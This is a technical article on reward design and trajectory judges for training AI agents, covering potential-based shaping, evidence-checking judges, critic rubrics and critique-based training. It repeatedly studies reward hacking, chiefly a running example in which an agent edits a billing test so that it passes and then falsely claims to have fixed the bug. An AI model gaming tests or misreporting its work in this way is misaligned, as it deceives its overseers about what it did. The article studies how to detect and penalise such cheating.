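Partial credit can itself cause reward hacking. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. According to Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't penalize it for driving away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, the agent loses 1 point for each move, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and gets a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction. A forward move then gains 2 points and a backward move loses only 1, so the agent can collect more than 100 points by going back and forth for long enough.

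A coding agent that gets a bonus whenever a failing test starts to pass could collect it repeatedly by breaking and repairing the code. Giving each bonus only once prevents this, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that one-time bonuses can still change which attempts score best. It also warns that bonuses for every step can favor longer attempts or delayed finishing.

Under Hu and colleagues' reward, an agent can also learn to settle for partial credit, even though any attempt that passes scores higher than any attempt that fails. Suppose a risky plan passes 10 percent of the time and otherwise achieves nothing, while a cautious plan always gets 90 percent of the way and never passes. The risky plan earns 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.125 on average and the cautious plan earns 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, so training favors the cautious plan. Pass-or-fail scoring would favor the risky one. Hu and colleagues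 acknowledge that such reversals are possible when the outcome depends on chance.

They do guard against cruder exploits. The progress score falls when the agent destroys finished work, and a later stage gets no more credit than the stages it depends on. They also include a task only if 14 attempts to game its scorer all earn 0.

### Potential-based shaping

There is a way to reward progress without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that it is safe to add a reward of the form

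F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before an action and s′ is the situation after it. The potential Φ is a number that measures how promising a situation is. The discount factor γ is 1 or slightly less, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

To see why this works, take γ = 1 and suppose that an agent's progress goes from 0 to 0.3 to 0.7. The agent earns +0.3 and then +0.4. If it undoes its work and falls back to 0.3, it loses 0.4, so it can't profit from going in circles. When the attempt ends, the potential must return to zero, which takes away whatever credit the agent still holds. In general, the intermediate terms cancel and the extra rewards add up to

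γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where s₀ is the starting situation and s_T the final one. If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. Every policy begins in the same situation, so the total changes by the same amount for all of them and the best policy remains the best.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that for tasks that end after a limited number of steps, the potential has to be zero in every final situation. The original paper also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer can assume more about the environment.

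The potential doesn't have to be accurate. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) apply the theorem to a language model's progress scores. They argue that bad scores can slow learning but can't change the best policy. They checked this on a toy problem with three situations, using potentials up to 20 times as large as the real reward. They don't claim that their system learns faster or outperforms others.

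However, their formula loses its guarantee when the subgoal changes. The language model scores progress towards the current subgoal, and the formula uses the old subgoal both before and after each action. After a change, the next score it subtracts is based on the new subgoal, while the score it just added was based on the old one, so the terms don't cancel. The guarantee requires the formula to subtract the same score it added at the previous step, even if the judge has since changed its criteria.

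A judge's free-form progress score has no such guarantee. If a judge rates each step by how useful it looks, an agent can collect points for many steps and lose nothing when it undoes them. If the judge instead gives one progress score at the end, as in the table of failed attempts, the agent keeps that credit even though it failed. A developer can turn a judge's scores into a potential by rewarding only changes in the score and taking the credit back at the end. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) builds a reward this way from a progress function defined by a language model.

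With GRPO, however, this correction removes the benefit of shaping. If the potential returns to zero at the end, the extra rewards add up to the same total for every attempt at a task, so four failed attempts still have equal totals and zero advantages. Potential-based shaping can only help an algorithm that credits individual steps. Hu and colleagues use one total per attempt, so they let the agent keep its final progress score, even though this changes what they are optimizing.

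The theorem also guarantees only that shaping preserves the policies that are optimal under the original reward. If an agent can pass by editing the tests, doing so is still an optimal policy after shaping.

### The case for outcome-only rewards

Outcome rewards are easy to compute. Karpathy told Patel that checking a final answer is a simple comparison, but that there is no obvious way to automate partial credit. If an agent makes eight attempts of 100 steps each, a test suite has to run eight times, while a judge that scores every step has to make 800 assessments.

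Outcome rewards also give the agent fewer things to exploit. A developer who uses only a test suite has only the test suite to protect. Adding a progress score creates another target, and if that score comes from a language model, Karpathy expects the agent to find its errors over long training. An outcome reward also leaves the method open, so a model can discover solutions that no human would have thought of. A judge might mark down an unfamiliar approach long before it succeeds. *HarnessMDP* (2026), a project that trains a controller for language-model agents, proves that potential-based shaping is safe for its setting, but its experiments set every potential to zero and reward only the final quality of the work.

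Developers can also make outcome rewards more informative by choosing easier tasks. When an agent attempts a task eight times with a pass rate of 50 percent, all eight results are the same in fewer than 1 percent of groups. At a pass rate of 20 percent, this happens in only about 17 percent of groups. Partial credit is therefore most useful when an agent almost never passes and the developer can't find easier versions of the task to start with.

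## What does a trajectory judge look at, and what does it report?

Unlike a test suite, a trajectory judge can distinguish attempts C and D in the bug example. To do so, it has to find the relevant parts of a long record, check whether the agent's account is true, and work out where the attempt went wrong. It then reports scores, labels or written advice. Most systems do only some of this.

### Choosing what to read

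The cheapest judge to run reads only the agent's final answer. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what it would miss. A user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on savings for a house, and the agent replies only that it has updated the report. The run behind that reply has 51 recorded events, and the task's rubric has 30 criteria. A judge needs the final state of the files to check that the stored savings goal is $20,000, and it needs the trajectory to check that the agent looked up the user's Chase account before reporting a total. It needs both to check the total for Amazon purchases, which is $1,147 in the saved report but $1,832.48 in the account data the agent retrieved.

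Reading a whole trajectory is expensive, so Sanayei and colleagues' judge, Sauron, keeps the log outside the model's context and searches it. A broad query locates relevant events, then a targeted one retrieves a specific value. Sauron achieved an F1 of 0.96, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of unmet criteria a judge catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Putting the whole trajectory into the context raised F1 by 0.01 and tripled the cost, while hiding the trajectory lowered F1 by 0.15. The test included planted faults, many visible only in the trajectory, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary runs.

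### Querying the environment for proof

Even a complete trajectory can lack the evidence needed to judge the result. The survey of screen-operating agents by Hu and colleagues distinguishes passive judges, which read a fixed log, from proactive ones, which gather more evidence themselves. Its main example comes from *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a phone agent that has to take two photos. The screenshots from the run may not show whether the phone saved them, so even a person might not be able to tell from the screenshots whether the agent succeeded.

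ProRe therefore gathers more evidence after the agent has finished. A general-purpose language model turns the task into a question about the phone, such as which photos are new. A second agent operates the phone to find the answer, then summarizes both the original run and its own findings as short claims. The first model checks where the two sets of claims confirm or contradict each other and decides whether the task succeeded. Checking a task tends to be easier than doing it. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, the same agent completed 67 percent of the checks but 54 percent of the original tasks, and the checks took less than half as many steps.

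Four earlier judges gained between about 1 and 6 points of accuracy from reading all the screenshots instead of only the last one. ProRe beat the best of them by 5.3 points. In a breakdown of its components, the share of all runs that the judge wrongly passed fell from 7.7 to 2.6 percent, but a version with crudely worded checks wrongly failed more than twice as many runs as a judge with no checks. The percentages are consistent with 116 runs, the number of tasks in AndroidWorld, which would make the full system's advantage in that breakdown seven runs. Dai and colleagues used ProRe to choose among attempts and left reinforcement learning to future work.

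A proactive judge also has to decide what to check and when to stop. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a presentation that needs notes on every slide. One slide without notes proves that the agent failed, but GPT-5.4 requested a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict. A judge can also alter the evidence, because clicking around in an application changes the state it is supposed to inspect.

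SmartSnap, another system in Hu and colleagues' survey, trains the agent to collect evidence of its own work, so the judge needs only a few screenshots. This gives the judge less to process, but it lets the agent choose the evidence used to judge it.

Researchers call judges that gather evidence "agentic". The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the term only for judges that perform at least one check, such as retrieving a document, verifying a specific point, or revising a judgment based on another check. Asking a model for the same overall score several times doesn't count.

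### Checking what the agent claims

The agent writes part of the record that the judge reads, so it could influence the judge's verdict. Some monitors remove the agent's commentary before judging, but *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) points out that the agent still chose the tool calls that remain. The paper notes that researchers usually assert this danger instead of measuring it.

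*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a separate project with the same name, divides evidence into "attested" and "asserted". If the judge opens a file after the run and finds the new text, that is attested evidence. The agent's statement that it saved the file is asserted evidence, which can help the judge decide where to look but can't establish that the agent met a requirement. The paper also distinguishes lasting from temporary evidence, because a screen can show edited text that the agent never saved.

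One judge marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. It needs two separate checks before it marks a requirement as unmet. If it has live access to the machine and can't tell whether a necessary requirement was met, it abstains, so a developer can leave the run out of training instead of basing the reward on a guess. It rejected about 80 percent of agents' false reports of success.

Sauron checks individual claims in a similar way. Every claim must cite a place in the log or the final state. A program checks exact values. A separate model call checks interpretations, and it sees only the claim and the cited passage. If the judge claims that the agent emailed the report but cites a source that doesn't exist, the system rejects the claim. Each verdict includes a "receipt" that lists its evidence. Without these checks, Sauron's F1 fell by only 0.03 and its cost fell by 40 percent, so some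 developers may reasonably skip them.

Comparing the log with the final state seems more important. Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in which an agent's action silently failed to change anything. Sauron caught all of them without false alarms. Two other judges had the full trajectory but flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones.

### Finding the faulty step

A useful critique has to identify where an attempt went wrong. Sanayei and colleagues tested whether Sauron could do this on TRAIL, a collection of 148 agent trajectories with 841 marked errors of 21 types. For each type, Sauron checked the trajectory for such an error and, if it found one, reported the steps cited in its evidence.

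With GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge found 73 percent of the marked error locations in general-assistant tasks but only 43 percent in software repairs. It correctly identified both the location and type of 44 percent of the errors in the assistant tasks and 10 percent in the repairs. The judges it was compared with did worse. A critique of a coding agent can therefore be right that there was an error but wrong about its type or location.

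A failure also often shows up some time after the mistake that caused it. In attempt C, the test fails near the end, but the agent made the mistake earlier, when it wrote the fix. A critique that mentions only the failing test is accurate but just repeats what the test runner reported.

### One overall impression or separate criteria

A judge can assess a run as a whole or check it against separate criteria. Separate criteria make it harder for a fluent report or a clever fix to distract the judge from a missing requirement, but they cost more to check if the judge starts its investigation over for each one. Sauron investigates criteria together when they need the same evidence, then gives each its own verdict. Investigating each criterion individually raised its cost by 63 percent without improving accuracy.

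Criteria can also be wrong for the situation. Sun and colleagues have the judge inspect the application before it writes a rubric, because otherwise it may invent requirements about files or buttons that don't exist. If the user asks the agent to save a note and the judge finds the application's storage folder, the judge can look for the note there but shouldn't add a requirement that it be saved there.

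*Correct Is Not Enough* fixes the dimensions in advance. One model writes a plan, and a second model, which doesn't change during training, turns the plan into code or an answer. To teach a reward model what bad plans look like, the researchers planted errors in good ones and had a judge score the results. The rubric for code has five dimensions. The paper doesn't pair them with the planted errors, but most of the matches are fairly clear:

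| Dimension | What the judge asks | Planted error it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Task understanding | Does the plan respect the task and its constraints? | A method too slow for the size of the input |
| Plan quality | Is the approach sensible? | The wrong algorithm |
| Step coherence | Do the steps fit together? | An off-by-one error |
| Action support | Does the plan support the final code? | Vague talk with no usable detail |
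| Non-leakage | Does the plan avoid simply supplying the finished code? | None |

The mathematics rubric covers problem understanding, strategy, coherence, calculation, and whether the reasoning justifies the answer. A solution can therefore score badly even if its answer is correct. The planted errors include arithmetic slips, confused units, forgotten cases, and stopping at an intermediate result.

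The planner receives only a reward, not the judge's written rationale. The reward is

R = 0.5V + 0.5QU

V is 1 if the second model succeeds with the plan and 0 otherwise. Q is the reward model's quality score for the plan, from 0 to 1, and U is how much the plan changes the second model's success rate from what it is without one. If a plan with a quality score of 0.9 raises the success rate from one in three to three in three, U is 0.67 and the last term adds 0.30. If the second model would have succeeded anyway, U is 0 and the quality score has no effect. If the plan lowers the success rate, U is negative, and a higher quality score makes the last term subtract more.

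U was necessary. In the coding experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, training on V alone gave an average success rate of 52.3 percent. Adding Q without U lowered it to 51.6 percent, while the full formula raised it to 54.9 percent. Evidently, a plan can satisfy a rubric without helping whoever uses it. This may not hold for tool-using agents.

### Critic Rubrics

The most developed system for labeling agents' behavior comes from OpenHands, which makes an open platform for coding agents. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 38,241 conversations between users and coding agents and divided them into 151,837 segments. Each segment runs from a user's request to the point where the agent declares it has finished.

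Language models proposed behaviors that separate good runs from bad ones, and experts merged, split and refined the proposals. The result, Critic Rubrics, has 24 features:

- Thirteen concern the agent. It may misunderstand the goal, ignore an instruction, study the existing code too little, fail to ask about unclear requirements, misuse tools, repeat a failed action three or more times, skip tests, leave failures uninvestigated, deliver incomplete code, mishandle files, add unrequested features, or take risky actions without permission. The last is a catch-all.
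- Nine concern the user's next message: its overall sentiment, and whether the user clarifies the request, corrects a detail, changes direction, asks the agent to commit or publish the code, worries about slowness or scope, complains, asks to undo the work, or raises something else.
- Two separate outside technical failures from those that the agent caused.

OpenAI's o3 labeled the segments, with instructions to cite specific evidence, preferably short quotations, and to answer "no" when uncertain. Its input did not include whether anyone later accepted the code.

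Information about real outcomes was scarce. For 6 percent of segments, the researchers knew whether the project had merged the associated pull request, meaning that it accepted the proposed change to its code. For 4 percent, they could also calculate code survival:

survival = the segment's lines that remain in the final merged change / all lines the segment contributed

If an agent contributes 100 lines and 80 remain, survival is 0.8. Survival credits each segment only for its own code, while a merge counts equally for every segment that fed into the pull request, even one whose code somebody later replaced.

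The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to predict both the behavioral labels and the chance of success, so it could learn to recognize behaviors even from the many segments with no known outcome. It takes about one second per segment, compared with 17 for o3. The critic returns probabilities and doesn't write critiques. It reads at most 64,000 tokens and drops the oldest part of longer segments. This truncation affects more than a tenth of segments and can remove the user's original request.

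Wang and colleagues tested the critic on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, with eight attempts at each. On the 148 tasks where some attempts passed and others failed, choosing the attempt the critic scored highest succeeded 73.8 percent of the time, compared with 57.9 percent for a random choice. The choice can't matter on the other 352 tasks, so the 15.9-point gain shrinks to about 4.7 points over the whole benchmark. A critic trained without the behavioral labels reached 63.6 percent on the same 148 tasks, which is good evidence that the labels helped.

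The critics' performance also depended on how success was defined. The best critic learned to count a segment as successful only if all its code survived. A critic that learned to predict the fraction of code that survived did worse than random choice, at 45.6 percent.

The critic can also reduce the number of attempts an agent needs. If the agent stops at the first attempt the critic scores above 0.5, it needs 1.35 attempts on average instead of eight, and its success rate is 17.7 points above random. The gain in success rate is hard to interpret because a critic trained without real-world data also gained 12.9 points in this test, even though it did worse than random at choosing the best of eight attempts.

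The evidence from real work is weaker. Given one segment whose code fully survived and one whose code didn't, the critic ranks the first higher about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Skipping tests and delivering incomplete code strongly predicted failure on the benchmarks but barely predicted real outcomes. Success was slightly higher when agents added unrequested features (by 4 points) or took risky actions (by 5 points). Perhaps agents do both more often once they have working code to publish. A judge trained only on accepted code could learn to overlook behavior that the rubric treats as a fault.

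The researchers also used the critic to select examples for training a coding agent, which then solved 239 of the 500 tasks instead of 233. That difference could easily be due to chance. They didn't use the critic as a reward in reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the results whether an agent would learn to fool it.

### A sample critique

Few of these judges give advice. (Agent-RRM is an exception.) Suppose the bug in the running example is in a shop's billing code, which splits a charge of $100 into three payments of $33.33 and so loses a cent. A good judge might write this about attempt B:

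> The agent did not fix the bug. The tests pass only because it changed one of them. At step 9, a test in test_billing.py failed because the three payments added up to $99.99. At step 12, the agent edited that test to expect $99.99. It never changed billing.py, and the original test still fails on the final code. In its closing message, the agent falsely claims that it corrected the rounding. The next attempt should restore the test and start with split_payment, which rounds each payment separately.

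About attempt C, it might write:

> The agent partly fixed the bug. At step 7, it traced the missing cent to split_payment, and at step 10, it changed the function to add the leftover amount to the last payment. Ordinary charges now add up, and 11 of 12 tests pass. The refund test fails because the new code adds the leftover only if it is positive, so a refund of $100 returns $99.99. The agent saw this failure at step 14 and stopped. Next time, it should handle negative leftovers too. The patch is three lines long and quick to review, but two other files contain copies of the old rounding code. A shared function would be easier to maintain but would change code that the user didn't mention. The request doesn't indicate which the user prefers.

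The factual claims in these critiques are easy to check, but the advice is riskier. Advice is more useful than a diagnosis alone if the judge has found the right cause, but it misdirects the agent if the judge is wrong.

The prose also shows a difference between the attempts that Critic Rubrics could miss. Both attempts would probably get the label for incomplete code. None of the 24 features specifically covers tampering with tests, so the cheating in B might appear only under the catch-all. A developer who wants to detect reward hacking would have to add a feature for it.

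### What the judge cannot settle

The judge can describe the trade-off in attempt C, but more evidence from the trajectory won't settle it. A shop that is losing money today may want the three-line patch, while a team that has to maintain the code for years may prefer the shared function.

Even if the judge scores each option on speed and maintainability, somebody has to choose how to weight the two. Suppose it gives the patch 0.9 for speed and 0.4 for maintainability, and gives the shared function 0.5 and 0.9. The patch then wins only if speed gets more than about 56 percent of the weight.

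A rubric's wording can settle this choice without anyone noticing. Critic Rubrics counts unrequested additions as a fault, so a judge that applied it strictly might mark down the shared function. Similar disagreements arise even over simpler criteria. Sauron disagreed with human judgments on 65 of 2,586 criteria, and all but three of these disagreements were about how to read the criterion, not about what had happened. In 34 of them, Sauron marked a criterion as unmet because of its literal wording or a single clause, although the human annotators thought the agent had satisfied it overall.

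The user can state a preference in the request, or the agent can ask for one. Otherwise, whoever writes the rubric or turns the critique into a reward makes the choice.

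## How can an agent learn from a critique when training needs a number?

A developer would want the agent to learn from the critiques of attempts B and C that it shouldn't edit the tests and should handle refunds too. But reinforcement learning needs an advantage, which is a number that can be positive or negative, so it can't use the written critiques directly.

Developers have tried several ways to help agents learn from critiques. The judge can give a score for training along with its critique. The agent can also read the critique and try again, and training can reward the new attempt. Alternatively, the number can come from how the model's own probabilities change when the critique is in its prompt. Developers can also use critiques to rewrite the model's instructions without changing its weights.

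Nearly all of these methods also rely on a test result or a known answer. Whether they reduce cheating therefore depends on what happens when the critique conflicts with that result, as it does for attempt B, which passes the tests by editing them.

### Adding a score to the outcome

Fan and colleagues tested several of these options with a single judge, Agent-RRM. They collected trajectories from a mix of models to expose the judge to many kinds of mistakes, and used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to label each trajectory with reasoning, a critique and a score. They instructed it to check whether the agent had called tools when it needed them, invented tool results or relied on unverified guesses, and never to reveal the correct answer. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, first to imitate 28,000 of these labeled examples and then with GRPO on a set of 90,000. The finished judge doesn't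 need the correct answer.

The agent also started as Qwen3-8B. It had six tools, including web search and a code interpreter, and it imitated 55,600 successful trajectories before reinforcement learning began. One version, Reagent-R, learns only from the judge's score and never receives the critique. Its reward is

R = R_rule + λ R_model

R_rule rewards a correct final answer, R_model is the judge's score from 0 to 1, and λ, the weight of that score, is 0.3. Another version, Reagent-U, uses the same reward but also lets the agent retry after reading the critique. These are their success rates, in percent, on the text questions of GAIA (a test for general assistants) and on two tests of web research:

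| Training signal | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | xbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 34.0 | 43.5 | 32.0 |
| Outcome and judge's score (Reagent-R) | 36.9 | 45.3 | 41.0 |
| Outcome, score and retries with the critique (Reagent-U) | 43.7 | 46.2 | 43.0 |

Adding the score gained three questions out of 103 on the text part of GAIA, which could easily be luck. The gain on xbench is more convincing. Fan and colleagues' results show a slight drop on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 94.5 to 94.1 percent, although they write that the score helped on every benchmark.

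They also varied λ, though only on xbench and a math competition. Performance leveled off between 0.2 and 0.4 and declined slightly at 0.5. They suspect that a heavier weight makes the agent focus too much on intermediate steps and too little on finishing the task.

All of these results measure correct answers, not cheating. To see what the formula would do to a cheat, we can apply it to the four attempts at the billing bug, with plausible scores from a judge that has understood all of them:

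| Attempt | Test reward | Judge's score | Advantage with λ = 0.3 | Advantage if cheating cancels the test reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixed the bug | 1 | 0.9 | +1.21 | +1.72 |
| B: edited the tests | 1 | 0.1 | +0.75 | −0.71 |
| C: missed one edge case | 0 | 0.7 | −0.84 | −0.36 |
| D: found nothing | 0 | 0.2 | −1.13 | −0.65 |

With λ at 0.3, training still reinforces the cheat, even though the judge is right about it. Passing the tests adds a full point to the reward, and a low score from the judge can lower it by at most 0.3. B's reward is 1 + 0.1λ and the group's average is 0.5 + 0.475λ, so B falls below the average only if λ exceeds about 1.33. That is more than four times the weight Fan and colleagues used, and far above the point where their agent started to get worse.

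### Letting the critique cancel the outcome

A developer can instead set the test reward to zero whenever the judge finds cheating. The last column of the table shows the result. B's advantage becomes negative, and the honest fix stands out more than before. C's advantage is still negative, but much closer to zero.

The judge's mistakes do more harm when a finding of cheating can cancel the test reward. Suppose the judge correctly flags B but also wrongly flags A and scores it 0.1. If the developer only adds the judge's score to the test reward, A's advantage falls from +1.21 to +0.99, so training still reinforces the honest fix. If a finding of cheating cancels the test reward, A's advantage falls from +1.72 to −0.70, while C, which still fails a test, gets +1.71. Training then discourages A, the only complete fix in the group.

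Missed cheats matter as well. Suppose the agent always passes when it cheats and passes 30 percent of the time when it works honestly. Ignoring the small bonus from the judge's score, cheating earns an average reward of m, where m is the share of cheats the judge misses. Honest work earns 0.3(1 − f), where f is the share of honest fixes the judge wrongly flags. If f is 10 percent, the judge has to catch more than 73 percent of cheats for honest work to earn more than cheating. On a harder task, where honest work passes only 5 percent of the time, the judge has to catch more than 95 percent. The judge therefore needs to be most reliable on the tasks the agent finds hardest.

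To discourage a cheat that passes the tests, a critique must be able to override them. A very large λ does this gradually, while a cancellation rule does it all at once. Some evidence for the rule comes from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems with two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. Brevity is much easier to learn than mathematics, so models quickly learned to be brief, and their accuracy dropped at first. Halving the weight of the length reward barely changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit.

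Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. Accuracy on competition problems rose from 50.2 to 53.3 percent with GRPO, and from 53.1 to 57.7 percent with the researchers' own algorithm. More answers exceeded the length limit, as one would expect when correctness takes priority. In the bug example, passing the tests is the easy goal and honest work is the hard one, so the corresponding rule is to reward a pass only if the work was honest. However, simple programs checked both correctness and length in the math experiment, and a judge's finding of cheating is much less reliable than those checks.

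### Keeping several scores apart

The algorithm in that paper, also called GDPO, deals with a related problem. If a judge scores several dimensions, developers usually add up the scores and let GRPO normalize the total, which can erase differences. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail criteria and two attempts, one of which meets neither criterion. The other attempt gets the same advantage whether it meets one criterion or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. GDPO normalizes each reward within the group first and adds the results afterwards:

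A = w₁A₁ + … + wₙAₙ

Each w is the weight of one reward, and each A is that reward's advantage, normalized separately. A final step rescales the totals across the whole training batch. With this method, an attempt that meets both criteria gets twice the advantage of one that meets a single criterion.

Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm on tool calls, mathematics and code, where programs computed the rewards. On tool calls, average accuracy rose from 30.2 to 32.8 percent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 39.2 to 40.9 percent for one with 3 billion. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses the same algorithm to train an agent that uses a search engine.

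In the bug example, separate normalization turns the judge's scores into +1.27, −1.12, +0.67 and −0.82. At a weight of 0.3, the cheat's advantage is still +0.66 before the final rescaling. It turns negative at a weight of about 0.89 instead of 1.33, because the judge's scores now have the same spread as the test results.

This stretching also magnifies the noise in nearly identical scores, even in groups where the test results would otherwise have outweighed it. Skipping the division by the standard deviation would help, but it can cause other problems. When the researchers removed the division from ordinary GRPO, the smaller model never produced a correctly formatted tool call in testing, whereas with the division it did so 76 percent of the time.

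GDPO also can't resolve conflicts between goals. In the paper's example, two attempts meet only the first criterion and a third meets only the second. The paper claims that GDPO preserves this difference, but when the criteria have equal weights, their separate advantages cancel and all three attempts get zero. Whatever the weights, the algorithm combines the dimensions into one advantage per attempt before it updates the model.

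### Trying again with the critique in view

An agent can also use the critique itself. Fan and colleagues describe a question that asks what Encyclopedia Britannica gives as the explosive force of a 1908 catastrophe, the Tunguska explosion, and which American nuclear test had the same yield. The agent assumed a yield of about 5 megatons based on its search results and answered "Cannikin". The critique pointed out that it had never opened the Britannica page. On its second try, the agent opened the page, found a figure of 15 megatons and correctly answered "Bravo".

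Without any training, such retries raised Qwen3-8B's score on GAIA from 21.4 to 25.2 percent. But a second try can succeed for reasons unrelated to the critique. In the paper's other example, the agent is asked how many hours each of four painters worked if each worked 9 hours a day for 21 days. The agent wrongly divided the total by four. The critique identified only a missing print statement in a piece of code, not this error, but the agent still got the right answer on the retry.

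Reagent-U makes these retries part of training. For each question, the agent makes a group of first attempts, the judge critiques each one, and the agent retries each one with the first attempt and its critique in the prompt. The algorithm pools the first attempts and retries, rewards every attempt with the formula above, and computes advantages across the pool. This can help when every first attempt fails, because a successful retry still gives the agent a success to learn from.

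Reagent-U scored 43.7 percent on GAIA and Reagent-R scored 36.9, but the comparison isn't a fair test of written critiques. The training settings list eight attempts per question. If Reagent-U makes eight first attempts and eight retries, it learns from 16 attempts, twice as many as Reagent-R. Fan and colleagues report no version that makes 16 ordinary attempts, and none that retries without a critique. The painter example shows why the retry control matters. Some of the seven extra correct answers may come from more practice rather than the critiques.

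This training also leaves a gap between training and use, because it makes a good retry more likely given a critique, but the finished agent works without a critique. First attempts improve only indirectly, because they come from the same weights as the retries. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) closes this gap by training the model to give the improved second answer in response to the original prompt alone. *MulFeRL* (2026) repeats the cycle of feedback and new answers over several turns.

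Retries don't fix the problem with attempt B. If the agent reads the critique, restores the test and gets as far as attempt C did, the honest retry earns 0.21 at the scores in the table, while the cheat it replaced earned 1.03. Training therefore favors the cheat. If a finding of cheating cancels the test reward, the cheat earns only 0.03, and training favors the retry.

### Comparing the model with and without the critique

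A more direct method gets its numbers from the language model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next token at every point in a text. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) let a model make an attempt, then calculate the probabilities in that attempt twice, once with only the task in the model's prompt (the "student") and once with the feedback added (the "teacher"). Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so that the model learns to act as if it had already read the feedback.

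In this method, called SDPO, each token has its own advantage:

Aₜ = log [ π(yₜ | x, f, y_<t) / π(yₜ | x, y_<t) ]

Here x is the task, f is the feedback, yₜ is the current token and y_<t is everything the model wrote before it. For simplicity, we can treat opening the test file at step 12 as a single token. If its probability is 0.6 without the critique and 0.1 with it, its advantage is log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.79. The probability of opening billing.py might rise from 0.2 to 0.7, which gives an advantage of about +1.25, even though the agent didn't open that file in this attempt. If the critique doesn't change a token's probability, the advantage is zero. The judge doesn't have to give a score, and the model doesn't have to make any new attempts.

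With Qwen3-8B, SDPO solved 48.8 percent of a set of competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2 percent for an improved version of GRPO, and it reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. The feedback was error messages and failed tests, not a judge's critiques. Another group found a smaller advantage over GRPO using the same model and a test setup modeled on the original. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports 47.3 percent for SDPO and 45.6 percent for GRPO.

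SDPO could even spread a cheat. The method puts passing attempts in the teacher's prompt as correct solutions, and it can also do this when the teacher is correcting failed attempts at the same task. Attempt B passes the tests, so SDPO could use it as the correct solution when correcting attempt C. To prevent this, a developer would need the judge to screen passing attempts first.

### Critiquing each turn of an agent's work

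Agents that work over many turns pose another difficulty. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the GDPO group) first showed the teacher a complete successful run of the same task at every turn. On the retail part of τ-bench, this lowered the success rate of a 4-billion-parameter agent from 27.2 to 22.5 percent. They attribute the drop to the teacher favoring whatever the successful run had done, even when that action didn't fit the student's own conversation with the customer.

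Their method, HINT, gives the teacher less information. After the run, a "reflector", by default the same model with a different prompt, reads the whole trajectory and its outcome and writes a short diagnosis of each turn for which it has useful feedback. When the teacher rescores a turn, it gets only the diagnosis for that turn, the tool's immediate reply, and whether the run succeeded. In one run, the agent made up a customer's details, searched with them and got the reply "user not found". A teacher that had only this reply mostly penalized the made-up details. With the diagnosis, it penalized the decision to use that search tool.

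Liu and colleagues also compared three ways of using the same critiques, which makes this the most informative experiment on how to convert words into training. The success rates on τ-bench retail were:

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 27.2 |
| Imitating the corrected actions that the reflector proposed | 29.1 |
| Turning the critique's effect into one reward per turn | 31.4 |
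| GRPO with the outcome only | 33.2 |
| Adjusting each token (HINT) | 34.9 |

Two of the three ways of using critiques did worse than GRPO without critiques, partly because about a third of the critiques were wrong or empty. An agent that imitates a wrong correction learns the mistake, while with HINT, a wrong diagnosis only shifts some probabilities in one turn. Giving each turn a single reward loses the information about where in the turn the error is.

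HINT beat GRPO by just 1.7 points on 115 test tasks, and the researchers ran the two weaker methods only once. HINT's saving in compute is clearer, since it made one attempt per task instead of eight and took about half as many GPU-hours. The results on a web-shopping task and with a 30-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

In *HINT-SD*, Yeo, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that feedback on every turn is wasteful because many turns are already fine. Their method reads the whole trajectory, selects the actions that contributed to the failure, and trains only on those. On two tests of tool use, it beat a method with feedback on every turn by up to 13.6 points on average, and each training step took less than half as long.

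HINT doesn't add a test reward to its training objective, so in principle it could discourage attempt B even though the tests pass. If the reflector criticizes the edit at step 12, training makes that edit less likely. But the reflector and the teacher are both told that the run counted as a success, which might lead the reflector to approve the edit. The reflector is also the same model that made the edit. Liu and colleagues measured success rates but not cheating, so nobody knows how well this would work.

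### Training the teacher as well

A teacher that never gets better at using critiques eventually has little left to teach, because adding the critique to the prompt changes less and less once the student has absorbed the easy corrections. Li and colleagues therefore train the teacher too. Their method, variational policy distillation, alternates between training the teacher to tell successful attempts from failed ones and training the student to learn from the improved teacher, much as in SDPO.

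For the first step, they calculate how much more likely an attempt is with the critique than without it:

r = β log [ q(y | x, C) / π(y | x) ]

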